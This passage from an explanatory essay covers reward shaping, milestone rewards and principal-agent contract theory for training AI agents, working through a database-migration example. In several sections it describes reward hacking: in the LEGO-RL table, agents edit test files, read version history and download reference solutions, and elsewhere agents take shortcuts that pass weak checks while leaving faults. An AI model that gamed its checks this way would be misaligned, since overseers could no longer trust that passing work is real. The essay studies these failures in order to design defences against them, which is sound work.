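The agent can't change Φ(s_0), because s_0 is the state before it acts. A loop that returns to the same state adds nothing to the sum, and an agent that undoes a milestone loses the reward it received for it.

The discount factor in the formula is easy to leave out. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) reward changes in a milestone-based potential without it, and state that their method therefore lacks the guarantee. Without the factor, an agent that completes a milestone worth 0.25 and undoes it one step later gains 0.0025 at γ = 0.99, because the later loss is discounted more than the gain. The agent could earn about 0.13 by repeating this forever, a smaller version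 of the problem with the bicycle's circling.

Potential-based shaping can still greatly affect how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that certain learners make exactly the same updates if the designer drops the shaping and instead uses the potential as their initial estimate of how good each state is. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start, and the best potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. In the migration, those values equal the ceilings on the stopping reward, which rise by h/p with each milestone. With this potential, a successful attempt earns 0.06 and a failed one loses 0.02, so an agent working as it should averages zero at every step, and any mistake shows up immediately as a loss.

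Ng and colleagues built a potential of this kind for a grid in which the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. Klassen explains that they estimated how many steps a direct trip to the goal would take, then subtracted an equal share of those steps for each flag collected. The potential was the negative of the number of steps remaining. Since each step gave a reward of −1, this was a rough estimate of the true value, based only on the number of milestones reached.

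### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The last term of the sum, γ^T Φ(s_T), depends on where the episode ends, and an agent that can stop at any time can choose that point. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows the danger with an example that has two possible endings. The first earns a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of zero, the agent gets 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. It therefore prefers the first ending, which earns no reward, whenever γ is above about 0.1.

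His solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The sum is then −Φ(s_0) however the agent behaves. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The rule also covers endings that the agent did not choose, such as a time limit.

In the migration, suppose the potential is 0.25 for each milestone reached and there is no discounting. An agent that stops after three milestones has collected 0.75 along the way and must lose 0.75 when it calls "finish". If the designer leaves out that deduction, the agent keeps the 0.75 and the potential acts as a stopping reward. The increase for the last milestone then has to pass the same test as any other increase in a stopping reward.

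Giving no shaping reward on the final step doesn't solve this problem. Grześ, who had proposed it in earlier work, explains that the sum then ends with the potential of the state just before the last one, which can also differ between endings. An agent that stops by calling "finish" has been working in that state, so it still keeps the whole 0.75. In Klassen's bicycle example the goal has a potential of 9, but this does no harm because every episode ends there and receives the same 9.

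*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) adds a bonus for good reasoning to the reward for a correct answer, and presents it as potential-based shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. That guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end, but in the paper's own derivation the sum reduces to the bonus on the finished response. Suppose the bonus makes up half of the reward, so that a correct answer earns between 0.5 and 1 depending on its reasoning score, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A policy that is right 90 percent of the time with a score of 0.2 earns 0.54 on average, while one that is right 80 percent of the time with a score of 0.8 earns 0.72. Training would favour the less accurate policy. A developer may still want to reward better reasoning, but doing so changes the goal.

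The paper trains its models with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several attempts at the same task and rates each by comparing its reward with the others'. If GRPO uses only the total reward of each attempt, correct shaping has no effect, because all the attempts start from the same state and the shaping adds the same −Φ(s_0) to each total. Milestone rewards that do change the comparison between totals also change the goal. To speed up learning without changing the goal, the algorithm has to credit individual steps.

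*TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, bases its reward on how using a tool changes whether the agent would answer correctly. This reward has the form of a difference in potentials, but the method applies it to whole attempts under GRPO, and its test of the agent's answer only approximates the value of a state. The paper therefore uses the theorem to support the design but does not claim that the guarantee covers the full method. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) likewise treats reward normalisation as one of the features of modern training that make the guarantee conditional.

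Sources disagree on whether the designer may update the potential during training, for example as estimates of progress improve. *Length Value Model* (2026), which builds a potential from predictions of response length, recommends keeping it fixed because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly once it changes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a later theorem under which the guarantee still holds. It holds when the terms in the sum cancel, which requires the agent to give up the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on entering. If the potential of that state is updated in between, the two amounts differ and a remainder is left in the sum.

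*HarnessMDP* (2026) meets this requirement by giving each time step its own potential and setting the last one to zero. The paper is about the software that surrounds a language model and controls how it works on a task. It proves that shaping changes the objective only by a constant, but its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the quality of the final result. This is the simplest way to ensure the objective stays the same, but it gives the agent no guidance along the way.

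### When an employer can hold back all the pay

Contract theory has a similar result about the timing of pay. According to Green and Taylor, a principal loses nothing by delaying all payments to the end if both sides are equally patient and risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average amount. Suppose an owner plans to pay her builder 10 when the walls are up, and he has a four in five chance of finishing the house after that. She can instead promise him an extra 12.5 on completion, which is still 10 on average. The delay also gives him a reason to finish the roof, whereas he might walk away if he already had the 10.

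Delaying payment can become expensive if the two sides are not equally patient. A worker who discounts by 1 percent per step, employed by someone who does not discount at all, would want about 17 percent more for waiting 16 steps, the average length of the migration. Risk also raises the cost. Suppose the builder values money by its square root, so each extra unit matters less to him than the last. He would accept 1 for certain, but if he has only an even chance of being paid, the payment must be 4, which costs the owner 2 on average. Green and Taylor cite a model by Toxvaerd in which a risk-averse agent must pass several observable milestones. The best contract in that model balances protecting the agent from risk against giving him an incentive to work.

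Training an agent on its average return without discounting automatically meets both conditions. The agent is risk-neutral because the objective is an average, and the designer sets how patient it is. Delaying the reward slows learning, but potential-based shaping can reduce this effect.

Even a risk-neutral and patient principal may have reason to reward early milestones. In Moroni (2014), *Experimentation in Organizations*, several agents work on a project whose milestones may prove impossible. Each can save effort by waiting for a colleague to reach the next one, so the principal has to reward whoever succeeds. She usually does this with better terms later in the project, such as more time to experiment and less competition. She would otherwise cut the later work short to save on rents, so letting a successful agent do more of it creates extra value, which a cash bonus does not. She pays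 a bonus early in the project only if giving the agent more responsibility would lose her money.

Wolf finds a case for bonuses even with a single agent. In his model, nobody knows at first whether the project is good. A bad project may pass the first stage, but more slowly than a good one, and only a good project can pass the second. The time taken to reach the milestone is therefore evidence of whether the project is good.

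Suppose the project has an even chance of being good, and that each attempt at the first stage succeeds with probability 0.25 if it is good and 0.10 if it is bad. Success on the first attempt raises the chance that the project is good to 71 percent. If success comes only on the tenth attempt, the chance is 33 percent. Each attempt at the second stage costs 0.02 and succeeds with probability 0.25 if the project is good. By the rule h/p, the principal must offer a bonus of at least 0.11 for another attempt after the early success, and 0.25 after the late one.

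An agent can exploit this if the principal can't see his effort. If he idles for nine periods and then succeeds on his first real attempt, he knows the project is probably good, but the principal believes he has been trying all along and offers him the higher bonus. The more valuable the second stage is to him, the more he gains from idling, so the principal has to pay him extra for succeeding early. To limit that expense, she moves part of the reward for late successes into an immediate bonus. In Wolf's best contract, an early success earns only a longer deadline for the second stage, and the share paid as a bonus grows the longer the first stage takes. If the agent succeeds very late and the principal can hire someone else, she pays him for the milestone and gives the second stage to a newcomer, who has no private knowledge to exploit.

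An agent can raise its later rewards by stalling only if those rewards depend on how long the earlier stage took. A designer can prevent this by fixing S(m) before training and making it depend only on the milestones reached.

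## What makes a milestone safe to pay for?

If the stopping reward depends only on the milestones reached, the agent gains by reaching them in whatever way takes the least effort. Suppose the check for copied data in the database migration only compares the number of rows in the old and new databases. An agent that copies every row but garbles the dates earns the same reward as one that copies everything correctly. A milestone can also deny reward to an agent that found a good approach that doesn't pass through it.

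### Effort moves to whatever the principal measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which the principal can measure only some of the work. In one example, a school pays its teachers by test scores, which gives them a reason to drill pupils for the test and spend less time on curiosity, speaking and writing.

Suppose a teacher will spend ten hours a week on her lessons for a fixed salary and does not mind how she divides them. She agrees to the school's request for five hours of test preparation and five of everything else. If the school adds even a small bonus for test scores, an hour of test preparation pays more than any other hour, so she spends all ten on it. If a good education needs both kinds of teaching, and its value is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other, the bonus reduces that value from 25 to 0.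 Holmström and Milgrom proved that in cases like this the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure one part of the job perfectly.

Most kinds of work compete less completely than this. For an agent who does not mind risk, their formula for the best bonus per unit of measured work becomes

B₁ − d·B₂.

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work the extra unit displaces. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0.8 and d is one half, the best bonus is 0.6. If the two kinds of work help each other, d is negative and the bonus should be higher than 1.

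An AI agent with a limited number of steps must also divide them between checked and unchecked work. Suppose an optional milestone is worth 0.25 to the owner of the service, but an agent that pursues it skips unchecked work worth 0.20. The net gain of 0.05 is less than 0.08, the average cost of reaching a milestone in the migration, so the owner is better off not rewarding that milestone.

An agent can also cut corners within a single task. *Managerial Short-Termism, Turnover Policy, and the Dynamics of Incentives* (Varas, 2018) models a manager who can finish a project sooner by lowering its quality. The principal sees that he has finished but observes the quality only imperfectly, so she makes his pay depend on how the project performs later.

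In the migration, suppose the agent earns 0.25 for getting the tests to pass. A careful attempt succeeds with probability 0.25, a shortcut that leaves hidden faults succeeds with probability 0.5, and each attempt costs 0.02. If the agent can retry until the tests pass, it earns an average of 0.17 after costs from careful work and 0.21 from the shortcut. If the designer delays the reward and cancels it if the faults are discovered, careful work earns more once the chance of discovery exceeds 16 percent. The designer needs a better quality check when the agent's budget is tight. With only one attempt left, the shortcut doubles the agent's chance of earning anything, so the designer has to discover at least half of all shortcuts.

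### What a checkpoint costs

Adding milestones can also slow the work down. In *Managing a Project by Splitting it into Pieces*, Kim (2025) compares attempting a project directly, which takes a single breakthrough, with splitting it into two stages that each take one. The first stage has no value by itself, but the principal can verify its completion and so knows that the agent has been working. Without that evidence, she has only a deadline to stop him from shirking at her expense. If he completes the first stage in time, she extends the deadline by the average length of a stage.

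Suppose the direct route takes ten weeks on average and each stage takes five, so that splitting the project does not slow it down. With 20 weeks left and no extension, an agent who works throughout has a 91 percent chance of finishing in time by the two-stage route and an 86 percent chance by the direct one. With five weeks left, the direct route is more likely to succeed, at 39 percent compared with 26, because two breakthroughs are unlikely in so short a time. Kim proves that the principal should use the two-stage route throughout for a very valuable project and the direct route throughout for one that is barely worth doing. For projects in between, the principal should start with the two-stage route and switch to the direct one as the deadline approaches.

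This pattern still holds if splitting the project slows it down slightly. Kim's threshold for the slowdown depends on how much the agent gains by shirking, but it is never more than about a 17 percent increase in the average duration. Once the split adds more than about 26 to 33 percent, again depending on the gain from shirking, the principal should use the direct route unless the project is very valuable. If it is, she starts with the direct route, asks for a checkpoint in the middle, and returns to the direct route near the deadline.

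A designer who trains an AI agent can record its every action, so they have less need for milestones to detect shirking, but milestones can still slow the agent down. For example, if the agent could restore a complete backup into the new database in one step, a reward for converting the schema first would steer it towards a slower route. Designers accept this risk mainly because milestones help agents learn.

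### Milestones written by a language model

Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind used milestones to train agents that operate websites. Their method, MiRA, is the one mentioned earlier that leaves the discount factor out of its shaping formula. It first gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a task and a screenshot of the opening page, and instructs it to write exactly four milestones. For the task of finding the total on a particular invoice, the milestones were going to the invoices section, searching for the invoice, opening its details and identifying the total.

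After each of the agent's steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro also checks which milestones are complete. At the end, a separate judge model uses the instruction, the agent's actions and the final page to decide whether the whole task succeeded.

Four milestones still leave many steps without feedback. MiRA adds feedback between them with a progress critic, a model that learns to predict a run's progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The critic trains only on successful runs, with progress labels that rise in a straight line from one milestone to the next. In one nine-step run with three milestones, the agent completes the second milestone at step 4, where the label is about 0.67. It completes the third at step 6, but the label reaches 1 only when the run ends at step 9, so the agent's last checks also count as progress.

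During training, each step earns an extra reward of

α[P(s′) − P(s)],

where P is the critic's estimate of progress before and after the step and α is a weight. With α = 0.3, moving from 0.50 to 0.75 earns 0.075, and moving back loses the same amount. A second critic predicts whether the run will succeed and learns only from final outcomes. In a smaller experiment, keeping the two critics separate gave a success rate of 36.4 percent, compared with 32.8 percent when the success critic also learned from the progress rewards.

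According to Wang, Gooding and colleagues, the classical guarantee for reward shaping does not cover MiRA because the discount factor is missing and the success critic does not account for the added reward. The formula also never subtracts the progress reward at the end of a run. Without discounting, an agent that stops at an estimated progress of 0.75 keeps 0.225, and one that appears to have completed every milestone but fails the task keeps 0.3. MiRA thus adds a stopping reward of up to 0.3 to a completion reward of 1.

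Whether this misleads the agent depends on how closely the milestones track success. Of the runs that completed every milestone, 79 percent succeeded (the precision), but only 60 percent of successful runs had completed every milestone (the recall). The other successful runs took a different valid route, or the checker missed a milestone they had completed. Even so, ranking runs by the share of milestones completed put a random successful run above a random failed one 84 percent of the time (an AUROC of 0.84). These figures come from an agent already trained with MiRA, so the milestones may have been less reliable early in training.

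Adding milestones involves a trade-off similar to Kim's. Increasing the number of milestones from three to six raised precision from 0.73 to 0.85 but lowered recall from 0.61 to 0.56. A longer list rules out more failed runs but gives a successful run more chances to miss an item.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues tested MiRA on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites. The success rate of Gemma3-12B, a small open model, rose from 6.4 percent before any training to 43.0 percent. Most of this gain came from imitating example runs, which brought the model to 30.9 percent before it trained with milestones. WebRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method, scored 38.8 percent with a different model and 35.1 percent with the same model and training budget as MiRA. MiRA without its progress critic levelled off at about 35 percent. The milestones therefore account for roughly 8 points.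 With Llama3.1-8B, MiRA's lead over WebRL was only 2.4 points, not much more than the variation between runs.

The weight on the progress reward made a large difference, as a separate set of smaller experiments showed:

| Weight α | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 31.5% |
| 0.3 | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | 28.5% |
| 0.8 | 25.5% |

With a weight of 0.5 or more on the progress reward, the agent did worse than with no progress reward. Wang, Gooding and colleagues explain that it pursued the milestones at the expense of the task, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts. The best weight probably depends on the quality of the milestones, so 0.3 may not be best for other sets of milestones.

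MiRA also changed how the agent failed. The rate of getting stuck in a loop fell from about 33 percent after imitation to about 21 percent, while the rate of stopping with a wrong answer rose to about 31 percent. Some increase is expected, because an agent that gets stuck less often has more chances to stop with a wrong answer. But Wang, Gooding and colleagues saw the same tendency in all the agents they trained, and they attribute it to the reward for finishing. Training strongly rewarded successful endings, and the judge model often accepted a run that reached the right page without checking the details of the answer, a weakness that earlier milestones can't make up for.

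### Milestones from the environment or from past runs

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents BEACON, a method that detects milestones from changes in the environment, without using a model to judge progress. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, a program looks for messages confirming that the agent has, for example, picked up or heated an object. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it looks for moves to a page closer to the right product.

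BEACON cuts each run into segments at its milestones. Every action in a segment that ends with a milestone earns a reward, which shrinks by 5 percent for each step between the action and the milestone. Actions after the last milestone earn nothing. The algorithm compares a segment only with segments from other runs that reached the same milestone, so a later mistake doesn't count against good early work. It adds the result of this comparison to the usual comparison of whole runs by their final outcome.

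The method assumes that once the agent reaches a milestone, its prospects depend on its current state and not on how it got there. Whether this assumption holds is also a good test of a milestone. Two data migrations can both pass a row-count check, but if one has garbled dates, it is likely to fail later because the check doesn't cover something the rest of the job depends on. Wang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is only approximate in some tasks, such as those where the agent uses up time or supplies it will need later.

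They tested what happens when the milestones are missing or wrong, using a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| BEACON with half of the milestones removed | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| BEACON with milestones at random points | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| BEACON without the comparison of whole runs | 23.4% | 67.9% |
| GRPO, which uses no milestones | 72.8% | 56.8% |

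Random milestones were barely better than none, with a difference of 1.4 points on ALFWorld, or about two of the 128 runs in each evaluation. Removing half of the real milestones did much less damage than replacing them with random ones, so a designer who doubts a milestone should probably leave it out.

In the table's ALFWorld results, an agent rewarded only for its progress between milestones, without whole-run comparisons, completed 23.4 percent of tasks, compared with 72.8 percent for an agent trained without milestones. Wang, Yan and colleagues explain that training can then reinforce actions that achieve a milestone but lead to failure later. Removing whole-run comparisons did far less harm in WebShop, where reaching the milestones is closer to completing the task. Milestone rewards should therefore supplement a completion reward, not replace it.

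Someone has to write BEACON's milestone detectors by hand for each kind of task. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by inferring milestones from the agent's own runs. The agent attempts each task eight times, and the algorithm combines the attempts into a map of the states the agent visited. A state on the way to a success is a candidate milestone, while a state that recurs only in failed runs is a candidate trap.

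A state can appear in every success without contributing to any of them. If all eight runs pass through the same search page and four succeed, visiting the page does not distinguish the successes from the failures. MileGPO therefore scores each candidate milestone partly by whether the runs that visit it succeed more often than average. It then checks whether the step into that state brought the agent closer to the goal, and whether it led to success more often than other steps from the same starting point.

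Adding the inferred milestones without these checks lowered performance. The baseline is GraphGPO, an earlier method that rewards steps by how close they bring the agent to a successful ending. On ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar settings, GraphGPO succeeded 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 89.7 percent with unchecked milestones, 90.9 percent with milestones weighted by their scores, and 94.6 percent with the full MileGPO method. On WebShop, GraphGPO scored 74.8 percent, unchecked milestones 73.8 percent, weighted milestones 77.2 percent, and the full method 78.6 percent. Qian and colleagues repeated the tests but used a single random seed for training, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

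MileGPO also gives credit when the agent approaches a milestone but takes none away when the agent leaves it. Qian and colleagues note that this rule does not preserve the best policy. In principle, an agent could earn the credit again by stepping away and returning, as in the bicycle example. MileGPO limits this risk by comparing each step with the alternatives from the same state, including how close each brings the agent to the goal.

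### When the check itself fails

A well-chosen milestone is of little use if the agent can pass the check without doing the work. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, encountered this problem while training agents to repair software. Their verifier ran tests on the finished code and gave a reward of 1 or 0. During development, they found six ways in which the reward stopped reflecting the agent's work:

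| Failure | Rate before the defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the project's version history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history while the agent works |
| The agent edited the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits |
| The agent downloaded the reference solution | 1.9% | Restrict network access with a control the agent can't change |
| The grader applied the reference solution itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
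| The grader needed network access | Not measured | Package everything it needs in advance |
| The project's build was incomplete | Not measured | Report a setup failure instead of a reward of zero |

The first three rates do not show how often an agent earned an undeserved reward. For example, programmers have good reasons to read a project's history, but it may also contain the finished fix. The wide ranges suggest that developers can't rely on a rate measured in one setting and should look for these shortcuts in each new one.

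The agent does not cause the last three failures, and their effect on training depends on how the algorithm uses the rewards. LEGO-RL compares eight attempts at the same task. If a faulty grader passes all eight, the attempts tie and the agent learns nothing from them. A fault that affects only some attempts is more harmful, because it makes good work look worse than other work on the same task. Du and colleagues therefore exclude runs that end in an infrastructure failure, which were 2.4 to 7.1 percent of runs, depending on the software that operated the agent. They keep runs that reached the turn or token limit and reward them according to the verifier's result.

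Even with these defences, a reward for completion alone did not teach the agent when to give up. In one training run, the share of 500 test tasks that the agent solved rose from 63.8 to 68.6 percent, but the share on which it used up its budget repeating itself without progress also rose, from 1.6 to 5.4 percent. A rise in such runs is expected when the reward gives nothing for an honest stop, and it contrasts with the fall in stuck runs under MiRA. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks, models and algorithms all differ, and Du and colleagues inferred this kind of failure from repeated actions.

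Defences that cover the failures observed so far may not stop new ones. A designer can make new failures less likely by choosing milestones that are hard to fake.

### Choosing a milestone

A milestone should be necessary to the goal, so that every acceptable solution passes through it. Before training, a designer can collect several correct solutions that take different routes and confirm that each one passes the milestone's check. It helps to define the milestone by a result instead of a method. For example, "the new database has the right tables" is true whether the agent converted the schema or restored a backup, but "the conversion script has run" is true only if the agent converted the schema.

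A milestone should also be hard to undo, or at least still hold when the episode ends. Customers keep adding records to the old database while it is in use, so a copy that was complete at noon may be out of date by evening. The verifier should check each milestone again at the end, and the stopping reward should count only those that still hold.

The verifier should read the state of the environment rather than the agent's description of it, since confident claims can mislead judges. It should also read that state from somewhere the agent can't change. For example, a test result is a fact about the environment, but it proves little if the agent could edit the tests.

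Finally, the agent should earn each milestone's reward only once. Calculating S(m) from the final state ensures this. If the agent receives rewards along the way, the designer can record which milestones have already been rewarded or use a formula that takes the reward back when progress is lost.

For the migration, these requirements lead to stricter checks:

| Milestone | Weak check | Better check |
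|---|---|---|
| Schema converted | The conversion script ran without errors | The new database accepts sample records of every type |
| Data copied | The row counts match | The contents of every table match, including at the end |
| Tests passing | The agent's copy of the tests passes | Tests that the agent can't see or edit pass |
| Traffic switched | The agent reports the switch | The new database answers live requests and the old one receives none |

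The better checks take more work to write and run, and they still can't cover everything the owner cares about. A step also shouldn't be rewarded just because it is permanent. Deleting the old database would be the hardest step to undo, but the agent should get no reward for it because the migration doesn't require it.

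## What if only the agent knows how far it has got?

Some milestones leave nothing for a verifier to check. Suppose an agent has to find the cause of an intermittent fault in a program and then repair it. A test can confirm the finished repair, but until then only the agent knows whether it has found the cause. Green and Taylor studied contracts for projects like this, where the principal must rely on the agent's reports about the first half of the work. They found that the principal can still use those reports, as long as a false report earns the agent no more than a true one.

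### One breakthrough and one deadline

The analysis starts with the single-breakthrough project from earlier, in which an agent who works succeeds at a rate λ, while one who shirks diverts funding worth φ per hour to himself. Everyone can see the breakthrough, which is worth Π to the owner. She pays c per hour to keep the project running and can't charge the agent money. Neither side discounts later payments.

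The reward R must be at least U + φ/λ, where U is what he could still expect to gain if the project went on, because working brings him λ(R − U) per hour on average and shirking brings him φ. U can't be less than φ times the hours left, because the agent could shirk until the deadline. The cheapest contract gives him exactly that. If the deadline is T*, an agent who finishes at time τ then earns

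φ(1/λ + T* − τ).

The reward falls over time because an agent who finishes later gives up fewer hours of possible shirking.

A longer deadline makes success more likely but costs the owner more. Each extra hour adds φ to what she must promise the agent, however the project turns out. It brings her λΠ − c on average, but only if the project is still unfinished, which has probability e^(−λT). She extends the deadline until the two are equal, which gives

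T* = (1/λ) ln((λΠ − c)/φ).

Suppose the breakthrough takes ten hours of work on average (λ = 0.1), with Π = 100, c = 4 and φ = 2. The best deadline is then 11 hours, and the reward falls from about 42 at the start to 20 at the deadline. The agent finishes in time about two times out of three. If he could not shirk, the project would be worth 60 on average. Under this contract, he gets 22 of that and the owner gets 18. The other 20 is lost because she abandons a third of the projects.

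She abandons them even though another hour of work would bring in 10 on average and cost only 4. This seems to happen in practice too. Zhang (2015), in *Deadlines in Product Development*, asked 105 people with experience in the field how far they agreed that some products were still worth continuing at their deadline. The average was 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. In Green and Taylor's model, the deadline serves only to limit what the owner must pay to prevent shirking, and the best deadline becomes infinitely long as φ approaches zero.

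Zhang gives a different reason for early deadlines. If nobody knows whether a product is viable, the firm must offer more for a late success to keep a discouraged developer working. The developer is then tempted to wait for the higher reward. *Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) also combines a deadline with payments that decline as the deadline approaches. Its agent is an expert who advises on a project and wants to stay employed for longer.

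### Why a single deadline fails with two stages

Now suppose the project needs two breakthroughs, each taking ten hours on average, and the owner can see only the second. A project worth 100 would need 80 in funding on average, so it would still be worth 20 to an owner who could run it herself. But if she has to hire an agent who can shirk, she can make a profit only if

λΠ − 2c > 2φ + λφT*,

where T* is the one-stage deadline for the same Π. With these costs, the project must be worth more than about 155. The rest of the example uses Π = 200.

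Suppose the owner sets a single deadline for the whole project. With Δ hours left, an agent who has made no breakthrough can still make both breakthroughs with probability 1 − e^(−λΔ)(1 + λΔ). When little time is left, halving that time cuts this probability to about a quarter but only halves what he can gain by shirking.

| Hours left | Chance of both breakthroughs | Gain from shirking to the end | Reward that would make working to the end pay as well |
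|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59% | 40 | 67 |
| 10 | 26% | 20 | 76 |
| 5 | 9% | 10 | 111 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 4 | 228 |

With two hours left, the reward would have to exceed the value of the whole project. So an agent that hasn't had a breakthrough gives up before the deadline, and the owner keeps paying 4 an hour for no work.

She might try to prevent this by ending the project five hours before the deadline if the agent has not made the first breakthrough. But she has to ask him whether he has, and if answering "no" ends his funding, he will say "yes" and shirk for the last five hours, gaining 10.

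A severance payment of φΔ, here 10, removes the agent's reason to lie, because he now gets as much for honestly saying "no" as he would for pretending over the remaining time. The owner pays him 10 and saves 20 in funding, so she gains (c − φ)Δ = 10. An agent who has made the breakthrough says "yes" and continues on the original terms.

The payment has to match what the agent could gain by pretending. If shirking were actually worth 3 an hour to him, he could get 15 by lying and would turn down a payment of 10. A payment that is too high can encourage shirking. Zhang repeats a warning from earlier work that managers rewarded for killing bad projects can shirk, call the project bad and collect the reward. Severance of exactly φΔ adds no such temptation, because an agent without a breakthrough could already have gained that much by shirking until the single deadline.

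### A soft deadline

Severance ends projects that might still succeed. Green and Taylor proved that the owner does better with a contract that keeps the agent working. She guarantees funding until a soft deadline, T_s, and requires no reports before then. If the project is unfinished at the deadline, she asks the agent whether he has made the first breakthrough. If he says "yes", he gets a fixed time D to finish. If he says "no", she puts him on probation, during which she keeps funding him but ends the project at random, at a constant rate of 1/D per hour. If he reports the breakthrough before she ends the project, he also gets D to finish.

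She finds the two times from

(2 + λD)e^(−λD) = (λΠ − 2c)/(λΠ − c)

and

(1 + λT_s)e^(−λT_s) = φ(2 + λD)/(λΠ − 2c).

The left side of the second equation is the probability that a working agent has not finished by the soft deadline. In the example, the soft deadline comes after 14 hours, the agent has 15.6 hours to finish after a "yes", and the termination rate during probation is about 6.4 percent an hour. The agent earns a reward only for completing the project. Under one suitable schedule, the reward falls from 99 to 71 before the soft deadline. After a report, it falls from 84 to 33 over the time allowed to finish.

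The agent's best expected gain at the soft deadline depends on his progress and his answer:

| Has he made the first breakthrough? | His answer | What he does next | His average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | "No" | Works on probation | 31 |
| No | "Yes" | Shirks for 15.6 hours | 31 |
| Yes | "Yes" | Works to finish the project | 51 |
| Yes | "No", and he never reports it | Shirks on probation | 31 |

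An agent that has made a breakthrough loses by hiding it. An agent that hasn't made one does equally well by lying or telling the truth, and the usual assumption is that an indifferent agent does what the owner prefers.

The threat of termination has to be random because the owner must avoid giving the agent a reason to lie. If she allows more time after a "yes" than an agent without a breakthrough can expect by telling the truth, he will lie to get it. With a fixed first-stage deadline, she would have to allow less time after a report as the deadline approached. An agent who reported with one hour left would have only about a 10 percent chance of finishing. With random termination, an agent who makes no report can expect another 15.6 hours on average, however long probation has lasted, so the time allowed after a report can stay at 15.6 hours.

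About 41 percent of projects are finished by the soft deadline, and another 35 percent have had their first breakthrough. In the remaining 25 percent, the agent goes on probation. He then has a 61 percent chance of a breakthrough before the owner ends the project, and a 48 percent chance of completing it. When probation starts, it is worth an average of 21 to the owner, while firing him with enough severance to keep him honest would cost her 31.

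Overall, about 80 percent of projects succeed. On average, the owner gains 32.6 and the agent gains 59. If the agent could not shirk, the project would be worth 120.

Green and Taylor do not know of any funding body that openly draws lots. They see a similar effect in vague penalties, such as a warning from the US National Institutes of Health that a researcher whose progress report is extremely late risks losing funding. The owner can secretly draw an end date once and keep to it, instead of drawing lots every hour.

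She may find it hard to keep to the deadline, because when the date arrives she would gain more by letting the agent continue. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) examines this difficulty in a related model. The project is complete only after a fixed stretch of work without a setback, because each setback erases all progress. The contractor can hide shirking by inventing setbacks or by reporting real ones late. If he reports a setback when too little time remains to start again, the sponsor randomly chooses between cancelling the project and extending the deadline just enough to make completion possible. A sponsor who can't commit to cancelling should allow more time at the start, so that fewer projects reach the point where she would have to choose.

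The owner's need to commit depends partly on who can see the progress. In *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026), everyone can see it, but the agent's effort is hidden. The owner then needs no soft deadline or reports, and ends the project if progress falls below a fixed level. She can also use a series of short contracts that require no long-term commitment. However, she ends projects sooner than she would if she could observe the agent's effort.

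### Changing the reports and the stages

Green and Taylor also studied what happens if reports take some effort, if the stages differ in difficulty, or if the agent can't see his own progress. Their formulas give the following results for the example:

| Version of the project | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|
| Two ten-hour stages, with free reports | 32.6 |
| The same, but a report after the soft deadline costs the agent 1 | 33.3 |
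| The same, but neither side sees the first breakthrough | 30.3 |
| First stage averages 8 hours, second averages 12 | 31.9 |
| First stage averages 12 hours, second averages 8 | 33.9 |
| First stage averages 18 hours, second averages 2 | 37.6 |
| A single stage that averages 20 hours | 36.1 |

The owner gains from making reports slightly burdensome, for example by requiring paperwork, even though a true report is as much trouble for the agent as a false one. An agent who plans to lie at the soft deadline is certain to bear this burden, while an honest agent may finish the project first and never need to report. The owner therefore has to compensate the honest agent only for the cases in which he does report. In the example, a burden of 1 cancels the gain from half an hour of shirking, so she can allow an extra half hour after a report without encouraging lies.

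This works only if the cost is small and the owner asks for the report as late as possible. Green and Taylor (2016) explain in *Online Appendix for Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* that the owner should never require a costly report before she is ready to act on it, because the agent might complete the project in the meantime.

Making the first stage harder helps the owner because the contract gives the agent more time for that stage than for the second. A short second stage also gives an agent who falsely reports a breakthrough less time to shirk. But as the second stage shrinks to nothing, the owner's gain falls back to the 36.1 she would get from a single stage. Two equal stages are worse for her than a single stage of the same average length. A designer who divides a task at a point only the agent can see should therefore place that point late in the task.

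One advantage of hiding progress from the agent is that he may keep working near the deadline, since he could already be halfway there. But the owner then can't reserve extra time for projects that have reached the second stage. Green and Taylor proved that for every two-stage project worth funding, she does better if the agent can see his progress. In the example, the difference is 2.3. She would gain much more if she could verify the first breakthrough herself. The same method gives an average gain of about 48 in that case, so a perfect, free check would be worth about 16 to her.

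### When the agent chooses the reporting date

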